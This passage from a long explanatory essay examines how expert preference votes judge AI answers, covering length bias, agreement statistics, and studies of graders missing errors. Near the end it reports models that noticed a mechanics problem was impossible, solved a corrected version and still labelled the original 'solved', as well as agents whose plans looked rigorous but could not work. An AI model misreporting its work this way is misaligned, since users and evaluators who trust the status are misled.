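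- If the ratio has also been divided by its standard deviation, which is the usual way to make coefficients comparable, then *z* is 1 when the length gap is one standard deviation. The chance is then 53.5%, compared with 56.2% for Chatbot Arena's 0.249.

On the second reading, some or all of the contrast between the sites could come from the answers rather than the voters. Suppose the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.20 on SciArena, where every model gets the same thirty passages and similar instructions, and 0.35 on Chatbot Arena (both figures are invented). Dividing each coefficient by its own standard deviation gives 0.71 in both cases, so a given difference in length would influence voters equally on the two sites. Comparing the sites therefore requires converting the coefficients to a common unit, such as the effect of doubling an answer's length.

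The contrast over citations, described earlier, doesn't have this problem, because the sign of a coefficient is the same in any unit. Zhao and colleagues took 3,000 votes and had a language model label whether each citation supported the text. Supporting citations had a coefficient of +0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. The number of citations hardly mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039. Among the general public, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found coefficients of +0.285 for supporting citations and +0.273 for irrelevant ones in *Search Arena*.

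The opposite signs are the best evidence in these figures that SciArena's voters read for substance. Both kinds of citation make an answer longer and look more scholarly, so someone who voted on length or appearance would reward both. To reward one kind and penalise the other, a voter has to consider how each citation is used. But checking whether a source fits a claim is different from noticing that an answer anticipates a problem.

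Zhao and colleagues examined 200 votes that compared o3, the top-ranked model, with other strong models, mostly on engineering questions. They credited o3 with giving more detail about the papers it cited, using more precise terms, organising its answers more clearly, and covering more of the topic. Its broader coverage was most noticeable on questions about challenges or the state of the art.

One of their examples, from linguistics, shows what the detail consisted of. Two answers cited the same paper on how children come to use words with several meanings. Claude Opus 4 wrote that the average number of meanings rises quickly and then more slowly. The o3 answer made the same point and added how the researchers had measured it, by counting each word's senses in standard dictionaries of word meanings. Claude's sentence has 29 words and o3's has 41, and the clause about measurement takes up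 13. The whole difference in length is the extra depth. (The answers also put the slowdown at slightly different ages, about 31 and 32 months, on which Zhao and colleagues did not comment.)

The analysis can't show that o3 won votes because of these strengths. Zhao and colleagues identified them afterwards, knowing which model they were studying, and didn't report how often each appeared. They also didn't compare o3's winning answers with equally long ones that lacked the detail.

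### Law professors and their hurried colleagues

A study of law professors gives stronger evidence that experts don't judge answers by length alone. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 US law schools, all of whom taught from the same casebook. The professors submitted the kind of questions students ask after class, such as whether an offer expires when the other side makes a counter-offer. The research team chose 40, and each professor answered ten written by other professors. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, also answered them, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

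The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. Over 2,918 forced choices, the models won an average of 75.33% of their comparisons with professors. All 16 judges favoured the models overall, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56%.

The study also shows why a win rate and a Bradley–Terry score can disagree. NotebookLM beat or tied with every professor in direct comparison, but the Bradley–Terry ranking put Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third. The ranking accounts for the strength of every opponent, including Gemini.

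Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the text to see whether style explained the result. They standardised the features first, so each coefficient gives the effect of a lead of one standard deviation in that feature.

| Feature of the text | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length (logarithm) | +0.634 |
| Confident tone | +0.060 |
| Nuance in reasoning | +0.018 |
| Structure | −0.006 |
| References to legal sources | −0.058 |
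| Clarity (a reading-ease formula) | −0.262 |
| Teaching support (questions and prompts to the student) | −0.371 |

Length was the only feature associated with winning. All else equal, an answer one standard deviation longer had a 65% chance of winning. Clarity and teaching support were associated with losing, and the other four coefficients were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

All seven features are calculated from wording and sentence structure, not meaning, so they measure less than their names suggest. The reading-ease formula gives higher scores to text with short words and short sentences, so its negative coefficient doesn't show that professors like confusing answers. Similarly, a coefficient near zero for nuance shows only that the words chosen to detect nuance didn't predict the vote.

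Salinas and colleagues then used the seven features to predict how often the models would win. The models won more often than predicted, most clearly where the prediction was lowest, so something the features missed was helping them. That could have been depth, but also accuracy. Judges flagged 12.06% of the professors' answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 3.53% of the models', which suggests that many of these pairs included at least one unsound answer.

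The conditions also favoured the models. The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research, as if a queue of students were waiting. A professor who knew of an important exception might well have left it out. The models had no such limit on preparation, only a target length of 50 to 108 words based on answers the professors had written earlier. The study fairly tests quick replies after class, but it can't show how the models would compare with professors who had more time and could do research.

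The judging was also quick. Salinas and colleagues told the professors to expect about 45 seconds per pair and asked for 150 pairs in roughly two hours. That leaves time to read two short answers and form an impression, but not to look anything up. A longer answer could therefore gain an advantage just by seeming more thorough.

The 2,918 votes covered only 754 different pairs of answers, an average of almost four votes per pair. In the table above, the researchers accounted for this by treating votes by the same judge or on the same pair as linked. But they calculated the intervals for the win rates with the plain Wilson formula, which treats every vote as independent, so those intervals are probably too narrow. Still, the models' lead is hardly in doubt, because all 16 judges favored them.

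### How an adjustment can remove depth

Adjusting for length every time can penalize useful detail, because naming an edge case takes words. In the payment example, the answer would have been worse without the 20-word sentence that told the developer to reserve the key and check with the provider.

An invented example shows what the adjustment does. Suppose experts don't care about length, but each useful edge case adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds of winning and takes 50 words to explain. System A regularly covers two more edge cases than system B, so its answers are 100 words longer. Its log-odds of winning are 0.8, which gives it 69% of the votes.

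If edge cases are the only reason answers differ in length, the votes will follow length perfectly, at 0.4 for every 50 words. The model then attributes A's whole advantage to its extra 100 words. After adjustment, the two systems have equal scores, and the ranking no longer reflects A's better coverage.

Suppose instead that the experts ignore edge cases and simply like long answers, at the same rate of 0.4 for every 50 words. The votes would look identical. An evaluator couldn't tell which explanation is true from the wins, losses and word counts, even with another 20,000 votes of the same kind.

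Real answers vary in length for both good and bad reasons. Suppose experts again care only about edge cases, but half of the variation in length comes from edge cases and half from padding. The length coefficient would be about 0.2 for every 50 words. System A would lose half of its advantage, and its expected win rate would drop from 69% to 60%. A system that added 100 words of padding would fall below B, even though the experts were indifferent to the padding.

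*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts a model judge's verdicts by predicting what the judge would prefer if the two answers were equally long. The paper explicitly treats length as a mediator, meaning a step on the path between a cause and its effect. Removing the effect of length therefore also removes any benefit of depth that needed extra words. The adjustment raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had favoured length more than Chatbot Arena's human voters did, but not that all of its preference for longer answers was a mistake.

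LMSYS, one of the developers of these adjustments, warned that length may be correlated with real quality, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Arena gave a similar warning when it introduced an adjustment for emotional tone, since cheerful answers might also be better.

Some evidence suggests that voters' preference for longer answers depends on the question. On Search Arena, the length coefficient was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions, where there is less to add. If voters favored length equally for every question, the two figures would have been similar. However, Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and the voters were ordinary users.

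Until someone has separated the two causes, evaluators should publish the rankings from before and after the length adjustment. If A leads in both, length doesn't explain its lead. If the lead disappears after the adjustment, they should read a sample of A's longer answers to see what the extra words add. They could also have a non-voting expert count the useful edge cases in each answer, then include that count in the model as a separate term alongside length. However, any depth the expert misses will still show up as an effect of length.

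### A length-matched test

An experiment can separate depth from length by changing one without the other. The three-version test suggested earlier does this. For the PostgreSQL question, the versions might be:

- **Short:** 40 words giving the command that builds the index and the one that shows whether the database uses it.
- **Deep:** the same 40 words, plus 60 explaining that the ordinary command blocks new orders and how to avoid this.
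- **Padded:** the same 40 words, plus 60 about the history of database indexes.

Length can't explain a preference between Deep and Padded, which are equally long, and depth can't explain one between Padded and Short, which contain the same useful advice. The next table shows the share of votes the first-named version would win under three invented assumptions about what experts reward. All three give Deep a total advantage of 0.6 in log-odds over Short.

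| Comparison | Only length counts | Only depth counts | Both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep against Short | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Deep against Padded | 50% | 65% | 57% |
| Padded against Short | 65% | 50% | 57% |

Most evaluations make the comparison in the first row, but its result is the same whichever assumption is true. The comparisons in the other two rows distinguish between the assumptions.

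Padding may also annoy people. If Padded loses to Short, part of Deep's win over Padded could be a penalty for the padding. To guard against this, a fourth version uses 40 words, including a brief warning about blocked orders, and leaves out something less important, such as a polite introduction. Short would then need an introduction as long as the warning, so that it also has 40 words. If the version with the warning beats Short, neither length nor padding can be the reason.

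The test depends on the quality of the added passages. Two experts who won't be voting should confirm that every statement is true, that the edge case matters to this asker, and that the padding doesn't. The same person should write both additions in the same style. No voter should see the same question twice, because the second pair would reveal the experiment's purpose. An earlier study, Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, also used deliberately constructed answers, having crowd workers and experts compare machine-written ones with intentional flaws.

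The number of votes needed depends on how small an effect the evaluators want to detect. Telling 65% from an even split takes about 90 independent votes for each comparison, and telling 57% from an even split takes about 350. If three experts vote on each question and their votes have a correlation of 0.2, the evaluators need 490 votes instead of 350, spread over about 163 questions. At 20 minutes a vote, that takes about 163 hours of expert time for each row of the table.

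## How far experts agree, and what their disagreement means

If system A wins 60% of comparisons, the experts may have agreed on every question and preferred A's answer on 60% of them, or they may have split 60 to 40 on every question. To tell these cases apart, evaluators give the same pairs of answers to more than one expert and count how often the experts agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two engineers judge the same 100 pairs, declare no ties, and pick the same winner in 75. Their raw agreement is 75%, but they would agree on about half the pairs if they both chose at random.

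Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement expected by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

For the two engineers, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative kappa means less.

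The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each grader chooses each answer. If both engineers choose A half the time, they'll agree by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of cases. If both choose A 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and even a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. Both engineers may choose A that often because one system is much better than the other, so a low kappa doesn't always mean that the experts judged badly.

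The number of options also affects how often graders agree. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people independently labelled 25 language-model outputs as "corrected" or "not corrected" and agreed on 84% of them, with a kappa of 0.68. When they used a five-level scale, agreement fell to 68% and kappa to 0.54. Each extra option gives graders another way to differ, so a test that offers "tie" and "both bad" will usually show lower raw agreement than a forced choice between the same answers.

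Agreement figures for larger groups can mislead in other ways. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), biomedical experts answered multiple-choice questions about 24 cancer studies, with three experts per study. At least two of the three agreed in 92% of cases, yet Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two graders, was only 0.34. The paper attributes the low alpha to the small number of graders per question. But a high rate of two-out-of-three agreement is also easy to reach. At least two of three people always agree on a question with two options, and they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance if there were four equally popular options.

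### Agreeing with oneself

Self-consistency is how often a grader gives the same verdict on the same pair a second time. Zhao and colleagues measured it on SciArena with 100 pairs from each of four disciplines. After at least two weeks, researchers repeated their own verdict 94% of the time. A second researcher from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. In engineering, the figures were 93% and 82%.

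If experts disagreed only because they waver, two experts would agree about as often as one expert agrees with their own earlier vote. On SciArena, wavering therefore accounts for roughly 6 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 12 come from lasting differences in what experts know or value. But some researchers may have remembered their earlier vote, which would make them seem more consistent than they are.

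The corresponding kappas were 0.91 and 0.76. Zhao and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which treats some disagreements as less serious than others. The unweighted kappa for two different experts would be about 0.70 if the verdicts in the sample were divided as they are across the whole site.

### Five experts and 600 judgements

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They hired five experts through the freelancing site Upwork, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science, and the fifth was a mathematician who had labelled computer science material before. For each of 200 real computer science questions, the experts read long reports by three of six research systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes.

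Two experts ranked the three reports in each of the 200 sets. Each ranking contains three pairwise comparisons, making 600 pairs in total, and the experts agreed on 55.0% of them.

A strict rule about ties is part of the explanation. If one expert narrowly preferred a report and the other called the two equal, Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement, as they did when experts picked opposite winners. The rule also lowers the agreement expected by chance. If each expert declared a tie a fifth of the time and otherwise favoured each side equally, they would agree by chance on 36% of pairs, and agreement of 55% would give a kappa of about 0.30.

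Hwang and colleagues also report that agreement rises to 82.9% if a tie set against a win gets half credit, but that rule can't produce so high a figure. The verdicts match on 55% of pairs, so even if all of the other 45% involved a tie, half credit would raise agreement to only 77.5%. They may have applied a more generous rule than the one they describe. If they gave full credit, for instance, only about 17% of the pairs had opposite winners. Their account of the scoring doesn't settle this, so 55% is the figure to use.

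The other part of the explanation is that several of the systems were about equally good. Hwang and colleagues recalculated agreement for smaller groups of systems, chosen by their place in the experts' final ranking:

| Systems compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% |
| One strong, one weak | 73.1% |

Suppose each expert independently has a chance *p* of preferring the better system's answer, and nobody declares a tie. Two experts then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.84, they agree 73% of the time. If the systems are so close that *p* is 0.66, they agree only 55% of the time, even though both experts are just as careful as before.

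Experts should agree less as the leading models become closer in quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example from creative writing. Seven readers were unanimous about pairs of stories that clearly differed in quality, but often split over stories from closely matched frontier models. The reliability of their averaged ratings was about 0.27, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study where the gaps in quality were wider.

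*Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the majority verdicts of experts with those of crowd workers, and the two majorities picked opposite winners in about one comparison in eleven. This rate hardly depended on how far apart the models were, so a narrow gap between models doesn't explain every kind of disagreement. One possible reason is that taking a majority removes much of the inconsistency of individuals but leaves differences in what the two groups look for, and these remain even when one answer comes from a stronger model.

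### Experts judging their own questions

Experts might agree more when they know the topic better, and Hwang and colleagues collected two further sets of judgements that bear on this. In the first, the four computer scientists each judged reports on five questions in or near their own field, giving 60 pairs. In the second, each of the five experts wrote five questions about research they knew intimately and judged the reports themselves, giving 75 pairs.

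Only one expert judged each of these pairs, so the results can't show whether deep specialists agree with one another. Hwang and colleagues instead compared the experts' preferences with those of a model judge. The model agreed with the near-experts 65.0% of the time and with the question-writers 57.3% of the time. With so few pairs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

In a follow-up experiment, Hwang and colleagues chose the ten questions in each set on which the expert and the model judge had differed most. They showed the experts 151 relevance judgements on which the model had disagreed with them, along with any reasons the model had given. In each case, the expert could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective.

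Near-experts and the experts who had written the questions both insisted on their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. The near-experts switched to the model's verdict significantly more often, while the question writers tended to call the difference subjective. A near-expert who switches may have learned something about the topic, or may have given way to a confident explanation. The question writers knew exactly what they wanted from an answer, but still accepted that someone else could reasonably want something different. Deeper knowledge might therefore reduce mistakes without bringing experts' verdicts much closer together.

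### Why 55%, 71% and 82% are not a ranking

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, which places them between SciArena's researchers and Hwang and colleagues' experts. But the three evaluations differ in almost everything that affects agreement:

| | SciArena | GDPval | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported agreement | 82% | 71% | 55% |
| Material | Two answers based on the same passages | A model's finished work and a professional's | Long reports by six research systems |
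| Possible verdicts | A, B, tie, both bad | Better, as good, worse | A ranking of three, with ties |
| One grader declares a tie, the other a winner | Presumably a disagreement | Half-credit | A disagreement |
| Second grader | From a closely related field | From the same occupation | Another of the five experts |

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. If two graders give scores *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub>, their agreement on that piece of work is 1 − |*H*<sub>1</sub> − *H*<sub>2</sub>|. Their agreement is therefore 0.5 when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

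Under this rule, Hwang and colleagues' 55% would be between 55% and 77.5%, depending on how many disagreements involved a tie. GDPval's 71% falls within that range, so the two groups of experts may have agreed equally well. Half-credit also raises the agreement expected by chance. With the same invented tie rate of one in five, random graders would score 52% under GDPval's rule and 36% under the strict one.

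SciArena's tie rule was probably strict as well, so its 82% needs a different explanation. Its voters declared a tie or chose "both bad" in only 11% of comparisons, so there were fewer chances for that kind of mismatch. The site also drew its pairs from dozens of models of very different strength, so many choices were probably easy. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed the same effect within GDPval. Graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a professional's.

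A single agreement figure is nearly useless without the tie rule and the list of systems, since an evaluator could raise it by adding a bad system to the test. Hwang and colleagues collected figures from comparable evaluations of research systems and found raw agreement of 68% to 84%, mostly with three or four systems instead of six.

### Three reasons for opposite votes

When two engineers vote for opposite answers to the PostgreSQL question, the recorded votes don't show why they disagreed. One engineer may have overlooked that an answer runs the CONCURRENTLY command inside a transaction, where it fails. One may have been tired and clicked the wrong button. Or both may have noticed the same strengths and faults, but one cares more about the explanation of locking while the other wants a short answer.

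*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) shows that identical scores can come from a difference in judgment or from a mistake. In this study, which is not about a technical field, annotators rated the cultural appropriateness of models' answers to Arabic questions from 1 to 5. Two answers each received scores of 1, 1 and 5. For one, the annotators disagreed about how deeply an answer about polygamy should examine religious law. For the other, one annotator mistakenly gave a score that contradicted their own written reason. Such mistakes caused only a few of the splits among the 50 answers with the widest disagreement.

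Comparing each vote with the expert's stated reason is a good way to detect carelessness, and so is looking for implausibly quick verdicts. Neither check will reveal an error that a careful expert missed, because that expert's reason will still match the vote.

Three SciArena authors reviewed votes from the wider research community and were able to judge 133 of them. They considered 98 clearly reasonable and 12 wrong. They found the other 23 acceptable but would also have accepted a different verdict. By their count, votes open to reasonable disagreement were about twice as common as wrong ones. However, only one author reviewed each vote, and someone else might have found some of the 12 defensible.

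### Same observations, different winners

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tried to separate what graders notice from how much weight they give it. They asked seven people to compare pairs of answers, choosing the better answer overall and also saying which had more of particular qualities, such as conciseness or depth of explanation. On the 21 pairs where language models had disagreed about the winner, two people picked the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed about the individual qualities 92.8% of the time.

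One question in the wider collection is why a second batch of pancakes browns faster than the first. One answer briefly explains that the pan is already hot. The other is longer and also covers leftover batter or oil and the type of pan. Of 21 model judges, 18 found the short answer more concise, and all 21 found the long one explained more. Someone who agrees with both judgments still has to decide whether the extra explanation was worth reading.

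Graders who see the same qualities in two answers can still disagree because they weight those qualities differently. Suppose one grader gives depth a weight of 1.0 and conciseness a weight of 0.4, while a second gives depth 0.4 and conciseness 1.0. The longer answer scores one unit higher on depth and one unit lower on conciseness. The first grader favours it by 0.6 in log-odds and chooses it 65% of the time, while the second chooses it 35% of the time. They would agree on about 46% of such pairs, less than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

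Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern among the model judges on a much larger scale. On 11,524 contested pairs, the models agreed on individual qualities 84.3% of the time but on the winner 49.8% of the time. When two models both gave clear verdicts on at least 20 qualities and agreed on all of those, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases.

The human figures need some caution. Cao and colleagues picked the contested pairs because models had disagreed about them, so low agreement on the winner was likely. They also chose only two or three qualities per pair, possibly ones that were easy to see. Most of the material came from general question collections, not engineering.

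A further weakness is that the models' high agreement on qualities counts only the cases in which both models gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. When Cao and colleagues also counted "no clear difference" as a verdict, the pattern reversed, and the models agreed more on the winner (a kappa of 0.49) than on the qualities (about 0.43). The models often disagreed about whether the two responses differed on a quality at all.

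They also agreed much less about factual accuracy than about style. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more accurate only 64% of the time. So different weights on the criteria can't explain all of the disagreement, and some of it was about whether the answers were correct.

Hwang and colleagues found signs that actual experts weigh the qualities of a report differently. In the two smaller sets, the experts rated each report on separate qualities before ranking the reports overall, so the researchers could compare each expert's rankings with their ratings. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on whether the cited sources supported the claims. The experts also differed in how much organisation and flow seemed to matter to them. These profiles are rough because they come from only five people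 and a few dozen pairs each, but they fit the NASA experts' disagreement about how much detail to include.

### One answer marked 1, 7 and 8

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Thai bar examination, describes a case in which experts agreed on the facts and still came to opposite conclusions. Three qualified examiners each marked the same 15 essay answers out of ten, scoring each answer individually rather than comparing answers. All three had the same question, official model answer and grading rules.

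The main issue in one question was whether a company was bound by a deal with an outsider who had acted in good faith. A candidate reached the right result on both parts and discussed good faith, but cited only the general rule and did not name Section 1023/1, the decisive exception in the model answer. The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8.

All three examiners noticed the omission. The strict examiner thought leaving out the decisive exception made the reasoning unusable, and the grading rules allow at most 1 for a correct result with unusable reasoning. The other two thought the reasoning was good, which earns 7 or 8, because the candidate had covered the substance of the exception without naming it. The rules do not specify which category such an answer belongs in.

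The examiners split the same way on two other answers to that question. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.34 for the question as a whole, compared with 0.75 for the other two questions together. Over all 15 answers it was 0.36, but with so few answers the plausible range is −0.09 to 0.71. Akarajaradwong and colleagues wanted to see how examiners mark without a prior session to align their standards, so they didn't hold one.

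An exception in law is much like an edge case in engineering, since the usual rule fails in both. One engineer could likewise give almost no credit to an answer about payments that leaves out simultaneous requests, while another treats the omission as a small gap in good advice.

The examiners might have agreed more if they had been comparing answers. All three would surely have preferred an otherwise identical answer that named the exception. But if the alternative had been an answer they all marked 5, the strict examiner would have chosen it and the other two would have chosen the answer without the citation. Examiners with different standards will make the same choice when one answer is better in every respect, but their choices can differ when each answer is better at something.

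### What more graders can fix

Adding graders works well against careless mistakes. If each expert accidentally votes for the wrong answer 10% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong about 3% of the time, as long as the mistakes are independent. Checking for rushed votes and for votes that contradict the grader's stated reasons is cheaper than adding graders, and can remove some of the mistakes before anyone counts the votes.

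A majority vote may not catch an error that individual graders often miss. Suppose each expert has a 30% chance of noticing that a command will fail. The chance that most of them notice is 22% with three experts and 16% with five, but the chance that at least one of the five notices is 83%. Extra experts therefore help catch such errors only if one person's finding can reopen the vote.

Discussion is the better remedy for missed errors, because an expert who sees the sentence a colleague objected to can usually check it in a minute and will often change their vote. Evaluators should also keep the original votes, because people sometimes change their minds to please a senior colleague or to finish early. Hwang and colleagues' three options (keep, switch or call it subjective) suit this kind of discussion, especially if the graders see each other's reasons without names.

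| What happens when graders see each other's reasons | Likely cause | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| One realises that their vote doesn't match their own reason | Carelessness | More graders, and checks on time and reasons |
| One checks a point they had missed and changes their vote | A missed error | Discussion, with the evidence attached |
| Both accept the same facts and keep their votes | Different weights | Reporting the split |

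When experts agree on the facts but weigh them differently, collecting more votes only measures the split more precisely. If 60% of engineers prefer Answer B, a panel of three will choose it by majority 65% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 85% of the time. The larger panel's choice looks more certain, but 40% of engineers still prefer Answer A. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) warns, citing earlier research, that majority voting can erase important differences between graders.

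Averaging can be worse, because it can produce a judgment that no expert made. The mean of the three Thai marks is 5.3, which falls in a category that none of the examiners chose. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a comparable problem in mental health, where experts judging the safety of AI responses disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies. Averaging two opposed approaches to treatment may produce one that no clinician would recommend.

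Discussion can still help here if it reveals why the weights differ. If the engineers pictured different people asking the question, a more detailed question will help. If the grading rules don't cover the issue, as in Thailand, whoever owns the rules can decide how heavily to penalize an omitted exception. The graders will then agree more often because they are following the same rule, but that rule may still not be right for every reader.

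How much the remaining disagreements matter depends on how the votes will be used. In *Whose Gold?*, the experts and the crowd ranked the six models in exactly the same order despite reaching opposite verdicts on individual pairs, although a list of six leaves few opportunities for the order to change. The law professors who compared answers to students' questions also all favoured the models overall. Someone choosing between two systems can therefore tolerate a good deal of disagreement, but someone deciding which of two answers to follow, or training a model on individual verdicts, can't rely on it to cancel out.

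A split among experts is most useful to readers when the report includes the experts' reasons. A developer who reads only that six of ten engineers preferred B can't tell why the other four preferred A. If the evaluators add that all four thought the asker was building a prototype, a developer who runs a live shop can choose B with much more confidence than the 60% alone would justify.

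## Checking the preferred answer against errors and results in use

Ten engineers can all prefer the same answer and be wrong about it. Their votes record what they thought after reading it, so someone also has to check it for errors they missed and see what happens when people use it.

### Errors that graders overlooked

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of this problem in software. The researchers took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and put them to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked the replies against the accepted human answers, documentation and tutorials, and found errors in 52% of the replies and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%.

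Twelve programmers then compared ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human ones on up to eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. The answers had the same formatting, and the participants could run code and search the web, though not Stack Overflow. They preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred contained errors. They failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time.

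Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so about 63% of the preferred ones would have been wrong even if correctness had played no part in the choice. The actual figure of 77% is not much higher, and it is based on only about 20 choices. The participants may not have been drawn to wrong answers, but the errors clearly didn't deter them enough.

When Kabir and colleagues asked participants why they had missed errors, seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and comprehensive, readable solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their lack of expertise. The study found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting errors in it, but a study this small could easily miss one. The time limit probably mattered too, because participants got through about five questions in 20 minutes, which left about four minutes to read and check each pair of answers.

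Eleven of the twelve participants were students, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. No one seems to have repeated the study with current models and experienced engineers. The 52% error rate can't be applied to today's models, which make fewer mistakes. The remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, but the rate at which people miss errors could have risen or fallen.

Kabir and colleagues also counted types of words in another 2,000 pairs of answers and found that the human answers used more words associated with risk than ChatGPT's did. They concluded that people warned about side effects more often. Yet the twelve participants rated the two kinds of answer about equally comprehensive. Word counts can't show whether the warnings were correct or useful, but together with the ratings they suggest that an answer can seem thorough while leaving out warnings an experienced programmer would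 give.

### Engineering answers that read well but can't work

A programmer can test code by running it, but a plan for a power network or a production line may look sound until someone puts numbers into it. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several AI systems on 53 open-ended engineering problems in areas such as scheduling and control. They counted a solution as feasible if it matched the data in the question and met every physical, safety and operating constraint. They judged this with numerical checks, and human experts confirmed the verdicts. Each solution also received marks out of ten for its modelling and reasoning.

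The table shows results for three of the systems running on the model DeepSeek-V3. EngiAgent is the team's own system, while the other two were designed for mathematical modelling and data science.

| System | Average mark for modelling and reasoning | Gave a numerical solution | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Agent | 8.12 | 11% | 6% |
| EngiAgent | 7.24 | 79% | 75% |
| DS-Agent | 6.76 | 77% | 28% |

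MM-Agent had the highest marks, but only three of its 53 solutions were feasible. Those three averaged 8.34 and the other 50 must have averaged about 8.11, so solutions that would work scored barely higher than those that wouldn't.

MM-Agent gave numerical solutions to only six problems, so most of its failures were unfinished plans. An engineer comparing two answers would probably notice that one had no numbers. DS-Agent's failures would be harder to see, because it produced numbers for 41 problems but only 15 of its solutions were feasible. The marks were scores on set criteria, not experts' choices between two answers, so they don't show how often an expert would be fooled.

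Zhou and colleagues describe a common fault in which some solutions added constraints that made the plan seem more rigorous but ruled out every workable option. An engineer who admires careful answers might credit those constraints without checking whether anything could satisfy them.

Sometimes the question itself is flawed. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable version and a version with a value or an assumption changed to make the situation impossible. The models had to finish with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't mention that a problem might be flawed.

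In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads must lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a gauge reading that puts this end 2.84 mm lower. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and declined to solve the problem. Claude Fable 5.1 also identified it, but solved the problem without the reading and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 treated the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.

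Three recent models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they received between them. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem, but still reported the original as solved. AI raters classified the replies, and numerical checks supported the result. Three other models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol) rejected all 30 impossible problems.

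An expert who read one of those 11 replies in full would see the correction and might reasonably prefer the reply to a bare refusal, but someone who looked only at the status and the numbers would be misled. In five of the replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, so even software that also read the field for reasons would have missed it.

In a follow-up, *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits* (2026), Yang and Wang tested whether such failures came from poor calculation. They set loads and speeds at known distances from a physical limit. If *c* is the limit and *d* the value stated in the problem, the margin is:

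*m* = *d*/*c* − 1

A beam with a load factor of 2.211 and a limit of 1.701 is 30% past the point of collapse. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together rejected only 3 of 60 impossible beams, even though each calculated the limit precisely enough in at least nine of ten cases when asked for it separately. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs they received, including some that were only 0.01% over the limit.

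The original wording didn't specify which of two beam sections determined the strength at one support, and most of the impossible beams become possible if the stronger section determines it. But when Yang and Wang stated the rule explicitly, Opus 5 still accepted 16 of 20 impossible beams, and 13 of those replies mentioned that the load was too high.

The models did much better when they had to judge only one thing. When asked only whether a load or speed could be reached, Opus 5 rejected all 40 new impossible designs it received, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 that it received. Neither rejected a valid design. Human graders may have a similar weakness, though these experiments didn't test them. For example, an engineer deciding which of two stress calculations explains more may not check whether the beam would hold.

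### What reviewers find after the tests pass

Studies of real software projects show that reading lets experts find faults that tests miss, although testing has looked like the stronger method so far.

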